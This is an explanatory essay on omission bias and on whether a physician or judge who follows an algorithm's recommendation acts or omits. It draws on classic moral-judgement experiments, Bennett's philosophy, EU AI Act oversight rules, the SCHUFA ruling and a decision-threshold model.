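# Does following an algorithm's recommendation count as an action or an omission?

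## What makes something an omission, and why advice complicates it

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm that someone causes by acting as worse than equal, or even greater, harm that someone allows by not acting. Psychologists have mostly studied it with short written stories in which it is clear which option counts as doing nothing, such as leaving a child unvaccinated, keeping quiet or letting a train run on. It is less clear when software recommends that a doctor operate or that a judge jail a defendant. Accepting the recommendation may feel like the passive choice, even though it leads to surgery or jail. If the operation causes harm, the doctor should expect people to judge her more harshly if following the recommendation counts as an action than if it counts as an omission. She may also feel less responsible for the outcome if it counts as an omission.

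An action (psychologists also say "commission") is doing something that brings about an outcome, such as giving a treatment. An omission is letting an outcome happen by not doing something one could have done. A doctor who injects a lethal drug acts, while one who writes an order not to resuscitate omits treatment, although she may intend the patient's death for the same reasons.

In daily life, people have good reason to judge harmful acts and omissions differently. People who fail to prevent a harm often don't know about it, while people who do harm usually know, want it more and go to more trouble. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) therefore speak of a bias only when people condemn the act more even though knowledge, intention and outcome are the same. Calling this a bias assumes that the distinction has no moral weight of its own. The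 philosopher Jonathan Bennett and utilitarians such as Peter Singer hold that view; Frances Kamm and others reject it. Spranca and colleagues reply that the defence of the distinction rests on intuitions about cases, and that philosophers' intuitions can be biased too. The experiments measure how people judge, so their results don't depend on who is right.

The line between actions and omissions is hard to draw. Bennett thought the only real difference was in how many ways each can be done. For example, there are few ways to get a man to eat something that will sicken him, but many ways of not stopping him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* covers several rival analyses, including counterfactual accounts, which depend on what would have happened otherwise. Spranca and colleagues found that people's judgements depend partly on features such as bodily movement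 and whether the harm would have happened in the person's absence, but they left the exact definition to later research.

A baseline, or reference point, is what would have happened otherwise, and people compare a choice against it to judge what the choice changed. For an untreated patient, the obvious baseline is the illness running its course. In most of the early experiments, the baseline, the omission and the existing state of affairs are nearly the same.

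### The founding experiments

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked students to imagine a flu that would kill 10 of every 10,000 young children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu completely but would itself kill some children. The students marked the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cares only whether the child lives should accept any rate up to 9 in 10,000. Most students stopped well short of that, and the mean tolerable risk among the reluctant ones was about 5 in 10,000, a figure from Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*. A parent who stops at 5 turns down a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 and leaves the child exposed to a flu that kills 10 in 10,000.

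In another of the 1990 experiments, 53 students considered the question as one of government policy, and 23% would tolerate no vaccine deaths at all in a compulsory programme. When the researchers changed the case so that the children who would die from the vaccine were the same children who would have died from the flu, the share who accepted the maximum risk rose from 9% to 47%. Many of the students, then, objected to killing a child who would otherwise have lived, not just to vaccines, and they gave much less weight to the children whom the vaccine would have saved. One student in a pilot study wrote, "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine."

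These vaccine studies have drawn the most criticism. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003), argued that the evidence for a general omission bias was weak, and that asking people to choose between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be a better measure than asking them to balance small probabilities. That seems a fair criticism of the exact figure of 5, but it has less force against experiments that involve no probabilities.

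In the tennis case, John West, a good club player, faces the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house dressing contains it. In some endings John recommends the dressing; in others Ivan orders it unprompted and John keeps quiet. Either way, John intends Ivan to get a stomach ache, and Ivan gets one. Of the 57 students who rated John's morality, 37 (65%) rated every silence as less bad than the corresponding recommendations, and only one rated an omission as worse. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or withholds the truth, 39 of the 57 rated the omissions as less bad. Most of the students who drew the distinction in the tennis case also said that John did more to cause the outcome when he spoke.

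Perhaps subjects suspected that a silent John wanted the harm less. Spranca and colleagues checked this in their second experiment with an ending in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Thirty-three of 36 students agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 still called the recommendation more immoral, and none said the reverse. The effect is smaller here, and Spranca and colleagues acknowledge that most subjects in most of their experiments did not distinguish omissions from commissions, so omission bias is an average tendency that is strong in some people and absent in many.

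Their third experiment involved a runaway train and a mechanic at the switch. Of 32 usable answers, 21 ranked switching the train from a track with two men to one with three as worse than letting it run towards three when it could have been switched towards two. None ranked it as better. One participant wrote, "If I do nothing, it's not exactly me who did it." When the train ended up heading for the smaller group, about as many people preferred switching it as preferred leaving it alone. People judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, but did not give helpful acts a matching amount of extra credit.

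The fourth experiment is the one to keep in mind, because it is a decision that an algorithm could plausibly advise on. A physician has a patient with a short-lived infection that carries a 20% chance of permanent brain damage. A procedure removes that danger entirely but has its own 15% chance of causing brain damage. In a control version the researchers swapped the two figures. Forty-eight students rated both options in both versions, from −100 (the worst possible decision) to 100 (the best), and the mean ratings for the physician were these:

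| Risk of brain damage | Doing nothing | Treating |
|---|---|---|
| 20% if untreated, 15% if treated | −38.0 | 53.4 |
| 15% if untreated, 20% if treated | 62.9 | −51.5 |

The students clearly preferred the lower risk in both versions, but they rated each option higher when it meant doing nothing. The safer option scored 62.9 when it meant doing nothing and 53.4 when it meant treating, and the riskier option scored −38.0 and −51.5. Averaged over both versions, doing nothing scored about 11 points higher than treating at the same odds. The students also answered as the patient and as a public health official, and the gap over all three roles was 16 points.

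The average does not show that a small group favoured leaving the patient untreated even when treatment was safer. This happened in 13% of those comparisons, whereas participants favoured treating in only 2% of the comparisons where treatment was riskier. One student agreed that treatment was slightly less risky but objected that "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred."

### Paul, George and the normal alternative

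One influential explanation of why people judge inaction more leniently starts from a story about shares. Paul owns stock in company A and considers switching to company B but doesn't. George owns stock in company B and switches to company A. Both learn that they would have been $1,200 better off with B. *Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) reports that 92% of 138 people thought George would feel more regret, although both men hold the same stock and missed the same gain.

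Norm theory is Kahneman and Miller's account of how people decide that an event is surprising or could easily have gone differently. They propose that people compare an event with alternatives it brings to mind, some remembered and some constructed on the spot, rather than with an expectation formed beforehand. The more easily a different version comes to mind, the more abnormal the event seems. Kahneman and Miller also hypothesize that people respond more strongly to an outcome when its causes are abnormal, which they call emotional amplification. George only has to imagine not having made the switch. Paul has to imagine a transaction that never took place, which is usually harder, so his loss feels more normal.

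As Baron and Ritov read norm theory, the omission is the reference point and scores zero whatever follows from it, while acts score above or below zero. Acts that turn out well should therefore get extra credit, and acts that turn out badly extra blame. The evidence only partly fits this prediction. In Baron and Ritov's version of the share story, 62 students compared two investors who reached the same result. When it was the worse of the two possible results, about 68% thought the investor who had done nothing would feel better. When it was the better one, a majority thought the investor who had switched would feel better, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Whether the investments had gained or lost money overall made no difference, so what mattered was the comparison with the option not taken. A reanalysis of the physician ratings also found the asymmetry between better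 and worse outcomes, but it was modest. Norm theory explains some of the bias but probably not all of it, since on its own it gives no reason to prefer a more harmful omission to a less harmful act, as some of the students did.

Norm theory helps with the question of advice mainly because it separates whether behaviour is abnormal from whether it is an action. Kahneman and Miller described Mr. Jones, who almost never gives lifts, and Mr. Smith, who often does. Each picks up a hitch-hiker and is robbed. Both men did the same thing, but 88% of respondents expected Jones to feel more regret, while 77% expected other people to criticise Smith more. The same act can therefore be normal for one person and abnormal for another, and the person expected to feel more regret may not be the one expected to receive more criticism. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018), a preregistered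 replication with 684 participants, again found stronger regret after exceptional than routine behaviour.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 American participants, each of whom saw only one ending per story. Participants again judged the harmful act as more immoral than the harmful omission and set higher compensation for it, by roughly half a standard deviation. However, they expected somewhat more regret from the person who had harmed by omission. The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) pooled 21 samples and found a similar average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, and there were some signs of publication bias. People do seem to blame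 harmful acts moderately more than harmful omissions, but it is less certain how much this affects their choices.

### A physician with an algorithm

Now give the physician an algorithm. It reads the patient's record and recommends either the procedure or leaving the infection alone, and the physician, who knows both risk figures, makes the decision. Following means choosing what the algorithm recommended, and overriding means choosing something else. A recommendation to intervene is advice to act; a recommendation not to intervene is advice to refrain. (In the tennis story the harmful act was itself a piece of advice, but the students judged John, who gave it. Nobody asked them how to classify Ivan's taking it.)

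There are now two candidates for the baseline. One is the old one, no intervention: the infection runs its course. The other is the advice: what would have happened had the physician gone along with the algorithm. Norm theory gives some reason to take the advice seriously as a baseline, although Kahneman and Miller were not writing about algorithms. A recommendation in the patient's file is a ready-made alternative, and a physician who overrides it and sees the patient harmed will have no trouble imagining the other course. The four possible cases look like this:

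| | Physician follows | Physician overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice to act** | Treats: departs from no intervention, matches the advice | Does not treat: matches no intervention, departs from the advice |
| **Advice to refrain** | Does not treat: matches both baselines | Treats: departs from both baselines |

When the algorithm advises against treatment, both baselines put the physician who follows the advice in Paul's position and the physician who overrides it in George's. Both therefore predict that observers will blame the overriding physician more if the patient suffers brain damage, so that finding would not favor one baseline over the other.

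The two baselines conflict only when the advice is to act, so only these cases can test them against each other. Measured against no intervention, the physician who follows the advice has acted, like George, while the one who overrides it has let the infection take its course, like Paul. Measured against the advice, the roles are reversed. Observers who blame the follower more after a bad outcome are using no intervention as the baseline. Those who blame the overrider more are using the advice as the baseline, or are responding to something else about overriding.

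The choice of baseline can change how strongly a decision-maker favours treatment. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, and Baron and Ritov use it to explain part of the physician result. Compared with no treatment, the procedure removes a 20% disease risk (a gain) but adds a 15% treatment risk (a loss). If losses count 1.2 times as much as gains, treating scores 20 − 1.2 × 15 = 2, against zero for doing nothing. If the baseline is instead the advice to treat, not treating avoids the 15% treatment risk but brings back the 20% disease risk, so it scores 15 − 1.2 × 20 = −9, against zero for treating. The margin in favour of treating is therefore 2 on the first baseline and 9 on the second, although treatment is 5 percentage points safer in both cases. If the risks are swapped and an algorithm advises against treatment, treating scores −9 on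 either baseline, because both baselines are now no treatment.

The weight of 1.2 is only an illustration. Any weight above 4/3 would make treatment the worse choice when no treatment is the baseline, but most of the students did not see treatment as worse.

The example also confuses two possible reasons for blame. When the algorithm recommends the lower-risk option, a physician who overrides it exposes the patient to more danger, and observers may blame her for that, whether or not they see the override as an act. An experiment can remove this difference by setting both risks at 20%. With the same weight of 1.2, treating then scores −4 against the no-intervention baseline, and not treating scores −4 against the advice to treat, so the preferred option changes with the baseline alone. Observers may still assume that the algorithm had information the physician lacked, so the experiment has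 to rule that out too.

Early studies hinted that people would not always prefer inaction. A few students in the fourth experiment preferred treating because doing something seemed better than waiting passively, and Spranca and colleagues suspected that this intuition might prevail where people expect action. Ritov and Baron mention that the bias toward inaction can reverse when the decision-maker holds a position of responsibility, as a physician does. A recommendation to operate might create an expectation of action where none existed, or it might not change how people see the operation.

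Four answers to the question of how to classify following are worth testing:

- Following is an action whenever the advice is to act, because the physician who operates has operated, whoever or whatever suggested it.
- Following is an omission, because the advice sets the baseline and only a physician who overrides it has changed the course of events.
- Following is neither, because people judge conformity with what they expect of a physician in that position and give the difference between acting and not acting little weight of its own.
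- The answer depends on the default, the option that takes effect if nobody chooses otherwise, so that following is an action where the procedure goes ahead only once the physician approves it (an approval system) and an omission where it goes ahead unless she stops it (a veto system).

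## The view that following is an action

Suppose a hospital requires a physician to sign an order before any procedure goes ahead. An algorithm recommends a procedure, the physician signs, and the patient suffers brain damage from it. On this view, she acted because she ordered a procedure that would not have happened without her. The advice may explain or even excuse her choice, but it doesn't turn the procedure into something she merely allowed. Had the algorithm advised her to leave the patient's infection untreated, following that advice would have been an omission, because she would have ordered nothing. Similarly, automation researchers call carrying out a wrong recommendation a "commission error."

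### What makes harm look like an act

Whether people would agree depends on what makes them see conduct as an action. Spranca and colleagues studied this in their last two experiments. They listed seven features that usually separate harmful acts from harmful omissions and wrote a story for each, with some endings that differed, as far as possible, only in that feature. In the fifth experiment, 27 people imagined themselves in every story and rated how immoral each ending was, from 0 to −100.

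In the story about absence, a soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one ending, the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it alone. In the other, he happens to be blocking the antenna by standing next to it, and he stays there. He does nothing in either ending, but if he had been elsewhere, the message would have arrived only in the second. Fourteen of the 27 (52%) thought it worse to stay in the way. When the researchers compared two acts in the same way, 14 people again gave the worse rating to the ending in which the message would have arrived had the soldier been elsewhere.

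In the story about movement, a shop cashier mistakenly gives you $100. Either she credits it to your account and you say nothing, or she puts the cash on the counter and you pick it up. Twelve people (44%) thought picking it up was worse. In the story about another cause, an angry man sends his neighbour's parked car down a hill. Either the brakes are faulty and he only has to move a rock out of the car's path, or he pushes the car himself. Nine people (33%) thought pushing was worse.

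The sixth experiment gave the same stories to 32 new people and asked them directly which features mattered morally. The researchers excluded 12 people who rated every pair of endings as equal or gave reasons unrelated to the question, and analysed the other 20. The table gives the results for pairs of endings meant to differ in a single feature. A cell with two numbers covers two such pairs.

| Feature | Rated the endings differently, in the expected direction (of 27) | Called one ending more immoral, in the expected direction (of 20) |
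|---|---|---|
| Harm would have happened in the actor's absence | 14, 14 | 7, 7 |
| Bodily movement | 12 | 5 |
| Another cause | 9 | 4 |
| Actor could do it repeatedly | 9 | 2 |
| Number of ways to bring the harm about | 5, 9 | 1, 0 |
| Others could detect it | 4 | 1 |
| Someone else shares the responsibility | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |

The figures out of 27 count people who rated two endings differently, but they may have done so for some other reason. For example, a few said the shop would find the mistake more easily if the money was in the customer's account. The sixth experiment is better evidence of people's reasons, and in it only absence made a statistically reliable difference on its own. However, 7 out of 20 is not far from 4 out of 20, so I would not conclude much from the fact that another cause did not reach significance. Absence came first in both experiments, so it is the best-supported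 single feature.

In the sixth experiment, Spranca and colleagues also asked whether the actor would have behaved the same way if he had not known that he could affect the outcome. They never wrote a story to isolate the effect of this ignorance. But when people compared an ordinary act with an ordinary omission, many counted ignorance as a reason to judge the omission less harshly, including 12 of the 20 in the story about the car.

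### Applying the features to the physician

Nobody in these experiments judged physicians or took advice from software, so extending their results to this case is an inference. The table applies the four features that mattered most to the two ways the patient can be harmed after the algorithm recommends the procedure.

| Feature | She signs, and the procedure causes the damage | She doesn't sign, and the infection causes the damage |
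|---|---|---|
| Did she move to bring it about? | Yes: action | No: omission |
| Would it have happened in her absence? | No: action | Yes: omission |
| Would it have happened if she hadn't known she could affect it? | No: action | Yes: omission |
| Is there another obvious cause? | Yes, the algorithm: omission | Yes, the infection: omission |

Following a recommendation may take only a single click, but picking up $100 is a slight movement too. The cashier story is also the closest of the seven to taking bad advice, since the cashier makes the mistake in both endings and the customer goes along with it. Reaching for the money still seemed worse to 12 of the 27. If the software requires a click to decline as well as to accept, movement no longer distinguishes the two choices.

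If she is absent, the order stays unsigned and the patient never faces the risk of the procedure. She could object that a colleague would have taken over, seen the same recommendation and signed. That may be true in a hospital where almost everyone accepts the advice, but then each of her colleagues could offer the same excuse. Ignorance usually has the same result as absence, because she would not have signed if she had never opened the file.

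The algorithm is the only feature of the signed order that favours calling it an omission. People often give less weight to one cause when they notice another, which psychologists call causal discounting, so a patient's family could easily think the computer chose the procedure. Spranca and colleagues accept discounting as reasonable when someone forces a person to do harm, but they think people overextend it to cases where the person was free to do otherwise, as the physician is.

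The experiments suggest that the discount is real for some people but too small to change the classification. When faulty brakes were a second cause in both endings, 18 of the 27 still judged the act (moving the rock out of the car's path) worse than the omission (failing to stop the car with a rock). In the sixth experiment, 15 of 20 did.

A recommendation also differs from faulty brakes because brakes can fail and send a car down a hill when nobody is there, while a recommendation in an approval system can't harm the patient until someone signs. Spranca and colleagues point out that if harm would happen in the actor's absence, something else must cause it. They suggest that people may accept another cause as an excuse only when the harm would have happened without the actor. If so, the algorithm gives the physician very little excuse.

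One result favours the physician. In a story about a car accident, the police are about to charge the wrong driver and a witness keeps quiet. Nine of the 20 participants accepted "the police are responsible, not you" as a reason to judge the silence less harshly than a lie. Only one thought the presence of a second witness mattered in the same way, and two thought it mattered in the opposite way. Spranca and colleagues conclude that people make allowances when the person whose role makes them responsible gets it wrong. An algorithm's recommendation may therefore excuse the physician more if people think it is the algorithm's job to decide and hers only to confirm, and should excuse her less if they regard it as one more opinion.

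I wouldn't read the table as three to one for action, because absence and ignorance nearly always give the same result. The better argument for action is that absence has the most evidence behind it, and that the algorithm is a poor example of the kind of cause that excuses someone. This argument also depends on the procedure needing her signature. In a veto system, where the procedure goes ahead unless she stops it, movement, absence and ignorance would all favour omission.

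If the view is right and operating is as risky as not operating, mock jurors should blame a physician who follows advice to operate more than one who overrides it.

### Bennett's definition

The experiments rely on people's reactions, which vary. Jonathan Bennett wanted a definition that did not depend on them. In his Oxford lectures, *Morality and Consequences* (1980), he complained that ordinary words such as "letting" already contain moral judgements. For example, whether you killed a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whose job it was to water it. Saying that the physician "let the algorithm decide" raises the same problem, because the phrase already partly criticises the physician.

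His replacement is a contrast between what happens because a person did something and what happens because she didn't, which he calls positive and negative instrumentality. The difference depends on what share of the ways she could have moved at the relevant moment, including keeping still, lead to the outcome. If only a tiny share do and she makes one of those movements, her instrumentality is positive. If nearly all do, it is negative.

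A "share" is hard to define because there are infinitely many possible movements on each side of the line. Bennett compares how specific the descriptions of the movements are. Drifting north-east at 5 miles an hour and drifting south-west at 7 miles an hour, each with the same margin of error, are equally specific, so they count as equal shares. Suppose that a vehicle is rolling towards a cliff and a rock in its path would stop it. A few dozen fairly specific movements would cover the ways in which John could kick the rock away. For each of them there is an equally specific near miss, in which his foot goes slightly wide and the rock stays put. The near misses alone make up as large a share as the successful kicks, and the other things he might do, such as sitting down or walking off, make up a far larger one.

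So John is positively instrumental if he kicks the rock away, just as he would be if he had pushed the vehicle himself. He is negatively instrumental if the vehicle is already rolling and he fails to put a nearby rock in its path. Most people would say that he "lets" the vehicle go when he kicks away the rock, and Bennett takes this as a reason to distrust the word. The physician might similarly describe her signature as removing the last obstacle to a procedure that the algorithm had set in motion, but on Bennett's definition, removing an obstacle is as positive as pushing.

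His definition also covers harm that is only a risk. He says that if someone opens a gate at a railway crossing, raising your chance of being hit by a train from 0 to 10%, and a train hits you, that person is positively instrumental in your death. If someone withholds a medicine, raising your chance of dying this week from 0 to 10%, and you die, that person is negatively instrumental. The physician's options match these cases quite closely. Signing raises the chance of damage from the procedure from 0 to 15%, and very few of her possible movements would produce a signature. Not signing raises the chance of damage from the infection from 0 to 20%, and almost anything she does will count as not signing.

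This only works if we distinguish the two kinds of damage. If the outcome is simply "brain damage", signing lowers its chance from 20% to 15%, whereas Bennett's definition requires conduct to raise the outcome's probability, either from 0 or to 1. So his definition lets us say that she brought about the damage from the procedure, but not brain damage in general.

In this calculation, the algorithm's recommendation is part of the circumstances, like the slope and the rock, and it doesn't change how many of her possible movements end in a signature. This is the clearest argument that following advice to act is an action. It would fail if the software went ahead by default, because then most of her possible movements would end in the procedure.

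Bennett's definition gives odd results in some cases. Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, considers moving faster than half your top speed. In three dimensions, the slower velocities fill only an eighth of the space of possible velocities, so moving fast counts as negative and moving slowly as positive. Bennett himself describes Henry, who is in a sealed room full of metallic dust. If Henry keeps perfectly still for two minutes, some of the dust will settle and close an electric circuit. Keeping still is the only way to produce this result, so it counts as positive, and Bennett accepts this. Neither case matters much here, since signing an order is a tiny share of what a physician could do on any reasonable measure. Woollard, in *Most Ways I could Move*, a critical study of the definition, still calls it one of the most promising attempts to analyse the distinction.

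A more serious worry is that ordinary people don't seem to care how many ways a person could have moved. In the sixth experiment, a government official protects a guilty friend by choosing a weak prosecutor from ten candidates, of whom either one or nine are weak. Only one person of 20 thought this number made a moral difference in one pair of endings, and in the other pair nobody thought it made a difference in the expected direction. The test is loose, because the story varies the number of weak candidates, while Bennett's definition concerns bodily movements. Still, I doubt that the many ways of not signing are why people blame the physician who signs. Bennett's definition gives the same answer as the features people do respond to, but probably for a different reason.

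### Whether it should matter

Bennett argues from his own definition that the distinction has no moral weight. If someone is to blame for a disaster, he argues, the fact that most of the other things she might have done would have led to the same disaster can't make her less to blame.

He then extends this to killing and letting die. Letting someone die is negative instrumentality with added features, such as knowing about the danger and having some responsibility for it. If these make any moral difference, they make it worse. Killing is positive instrumentality in which no other agent or string of coincidences comes between the conduct and the death. But a person who hires a killer is no better than one who kills, and coincidences matter only because they make the death harder to foresee. So if positive and negative instrumentality are equally bad, letting someone die is no better than killing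 them, other things being equal.

Someone who thinks the distinction matters will probably reject the starting point. They can say they never cared about shares of possible movements, so it isn't surprising that these turn out to be trivial. Bennett's extension is meant to answer this objection, but it works only if none of the extra features that make something a killing adds moral weight, which his opponents dispute. He also concedes that a sufficiently intolerable conclusion would refute a theory, and he worries that his view may make people who neglect the starving as bad as murderers.

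Part of his response is that the ordinary distinction often coincides with a difference in difficulty, since doing a particular thing is usually harder than avoiding it. He compares being banished to Liechtenstein with being banished from it. This difference would explain why we demand less of people who fail to help. But this explanation doesn't help the physician or her critics, because signing is about as easy for her as not signing.

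Jonathan Baron, who ran the 1991 experiments with two colleagues, reaches the same conclusion from decision theory. If the best option is the one with the best expected consequences, the physician should choose the 15% risk over the 20% risk, whether we call that acting, omitting or following. Spranca and colleagues allow that people might make better moral judgements overall by sticking to the distinction between acts and omissions than by reasoning from consequences every time, though they consider this unlikely. If Bennett and Baron are right, calling the physician an actor helps to predict how people will judge her, but it gives her no reason to refuse good advice.

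### Who decides, according to the law

Law and professional rules mostly treat the person who follows advice as the one who makes the decision. A physician who signs an order generally answers for it, though she can cite a recommendation in her defence. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as of 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that overseers can decide, in any situation, not to use them or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically. Article 14 mentions this risk particularly for systems that give "recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", which leaves the decision with a person.

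The wording of Article 14 supports the action view less than it first appears to. It lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as things a person may decide to do, but not following one. Its description of automation bias suggests that a person can follow a recommendation without deciding anything. Lawmakers seem to have given the overseer the decision while expecting that she might not always make it. The article also governs system design, so it doesn't settle who is to blame when a patient is harmed.

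It also does not apply yet. The EU amended the AI Act this summer through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include some in law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The later date probably applies to the physician's algorithm if it counts as a medical device, since the law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the Omnibus negotiations kept AI-enabled devices within the high-risk rules. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would apply the Act to such devices only to a limited extent.

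The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach to who decides in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, which is the action view in a commercial setting.

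In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, case C-634/21), the CJEU rejected that argument. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The judges held that calculating the score was itself such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, relying on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. They were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

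The ruling is good evidence that a score can be a decision even when a person takes the next step. It doesn't show that the person decides nothing, and the judges left open whether the bank's refusal could also be a decision. Their reasons also concerned access to information, which has little to do with whether a bank clerk acts or omits.

The ruling also shouldn't be applied directly to the physician, because the judges considered only advice to refrain. A low credit score in effect advises a bank not to lend, and the action view already classes following that advice as an omission. The physician who signs an order follows advice to act. The judges' test, which depends on how strongly the recipient relies on the score, may still apply. If physicians signed almost every order the algorithm recommended, it would be harder to maintain that the recommendation was only background to their decisions.

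## The view that following is an omission because the advice sets the baseline

In a hospital where physicians sign nearly every order the algorithm recommends, people come to expect the signature. Nurses may book a room and tell the family the date of the procedure before the physician signs. A physician who signs leaves these arrangements in place, while one who refuses has to cancel them and explain why. The omission view holds that signing allows events to continue and refusing is an intervention, although only signing orders a procedure. On this view, the recommended course has replaced the untreated infection as the baseline.

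In an approval system, no procedure takes place if the physician is absent. This counts against the view, since absence was the feature that mattered most in the experiments by Spranca and colleagues. But absence may be the wrong comparison for someone who is doing a job. A train driver has to brake to stop at a scheduled station, and without a driver the train would run through. Passengers still regard stopping as the ordinary course of events because the timetable sets their baseline, and if the train runs through they ask what the driver did. An algorithm's advice might likewise set the baseline for a physician once her colleagues rely on it, as norm theory would also suggest.

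The timing of the advice also seems to matter. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two studies in which people followed an algorithm more closely when they saw its advice at the start than when they first gave a provisional judgement of their own. The advice contained the same information either way. People who see the advice first may be using it as a baseline for everything else, though people may also just dislike changing an answer they have already given.

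### Defaults as advice and advice as a default

In the United States, people become organ donors only if they agree to it. A country could instead count everyone as a donor unless they object. People tend to stay with whichever default applies. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving and concluded that people do this partly because they take the default as a sign of what policymakers recommend. For example, an employee whose company enrols all its staff in a pension plan can reasonably infer that the company thinks saving is a good idea.

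The omission view depends on the converse claim, that a recommendation can work like a default. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a judge or doctor may see an algorithm's recommendation as the default action and be reluctant to depart from it. The converse doesn't follow from the finding about defaults, because a default hints at a recommendation only in that somebody chose it, presumably for a reason. A recommendation in an approval system doesn't take effect by itself, so the physician would have to treat it as a default when it isn't one. She might well do so if refusing takes effort, requires an explanation or attracts attention, as opting out of a real default often does.

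The 2006 finding also counts slightly against the omission view. If people keep a default because they read it as advice, some apparent inaction is a decision to take advice. Goldin and Reck (2017), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, point out that many models can explain why people keep defaults and that the data rarely distinguish between them. So it isn't safe to assume that people who keep a default feel passive, and even less safe to assume it of people who follow advice.

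### How an extra cost shifts the threshold

McLaughlin and Spiess turned the idea into a mathematical model. Someone, such as a hospital, designs an algorithm that recommends one of two options. A decision-maker sees the recommendation, adds what she knows herself and chooses. They call one option safe and the other risky. For a judge, jailing a defendant is safe and releasing him is risky. The physician considered so far knew that her patient had an infection and knew both risks. The model instead fits a physician who doesn't know whether her patient is ill, for whom treating is the safe option and withholding treatment is the risky one.

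She can make two errors, treating a healthy patient or failing to treat an ill one. Suppose needless treatment has a loss of 1, a missed illness has a loss of 4 and a correct decision has no loss. If she puts the probability of illness at p, treating has an expected loss of 1 − p, because it is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Withholding treatment has an expected loss of 4p. The two are equal when p is 20%, so she should treat any patient whose probability of illness is above that. In general, the threshold is the loss from needless treatment divided by the sum of the two losses, here 1/(1 + 4).

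McLaughlin and Spiess then add an extra loss, which the physician bears only if she overrides the algorithm and turns out to be wrong. Let it be 5 when she refuses advice to treat and the patient is ill, and 1 when she refuses advice to withhold and the patient is healthy. Her costs are now these:

| Advice | Physician's decision | Cost if the patient is ill | Cost if the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
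| Treat | Treats | 0 | 1 |
| Treat | Withholds | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0 |
| Withhold | Withholds | 4 | 0 |
| Withhold | Treats | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

After advice to treat, treating still has an expected loss of 1 − p, but withholding now has an expected loss of 9p. They are equal when p = 1/(1 + 9), so the threshold falls from 20% to 10%. After advice to withhold, treating has an expected loss of 2(1 − p) and withholding has one of 4p. They are equal when p = 2/(2 + 4), so the threshold rises to 33%.

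If a patient has a 15% probability of illness, the expected loss is 0.85 from treating and 0.60 from withholding, so the physician should withhold. But if the algorithm recommends treatment, her own expected loss from withholding rises to 1.35, so she treats. At 25%, the expected loss is 0.75 from treating and 1.00 from withholding, so she should treat. But if the algorithm recommends withholding, her expected loss from treating rises to 1.50, so she withholds. When the probability is between 10% and 33%, she always follows the recommendation, although it doesn't change the patient's expected losses.

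The probability p already includes whatever the physician has learned from the advice. If a recommendation to treat raises her estimate from 12% to 25%, a physician who bears no extra loss would respond to that information too. Advice therefore affects decisions in the model both by changing the estimate and by moving the threshold, and only the change in threshold could support the omission view.

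The shifted threshold makes the physician follow more often than is good for patients, because she no longer uses everything she knows. As the extra losses grow without limit, she departs from the advice only when she is certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. Their simplest example shows a milder effect. The physician and the algorithm each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the patient is ill if they add up to at least 1. With costs of 1 and 4, a physician working alone has an average cost of 0.40 per patient. If the algorithm recommends treatment whenever its number is above one half, the average falls to 0.20 for a physician without extra losses and to 0.22 for one with extra losses of 5 and 1. Following too often wastes about a tenth of the benefit of the advice.

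As a remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm less often recommend the option people are too reluctant to refuse. It could also return "don't know" in borderline cases, so the physician would have no advice to depart from.

### Why an error against advice might cost more

McLaughlin and Spiess give two motives for the extra loss. The first is institutional. A doctor who faces a malpractice claim has to show that she followed accepted practice, which is easier if an algorithm recommended what she did. A manager who hires someone unsuitable can defend the choice more easily if the assessment software rated the candidate highly.

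These penalties are probably lopsided. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against advice may annoy an insurer, but the patient is unlikely to sue her for it. A judge who jails a harmless defendant against advice may never hear about the mistake, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. The example therefore uses a much larger extra loss for a missed illness than for needless treatment.

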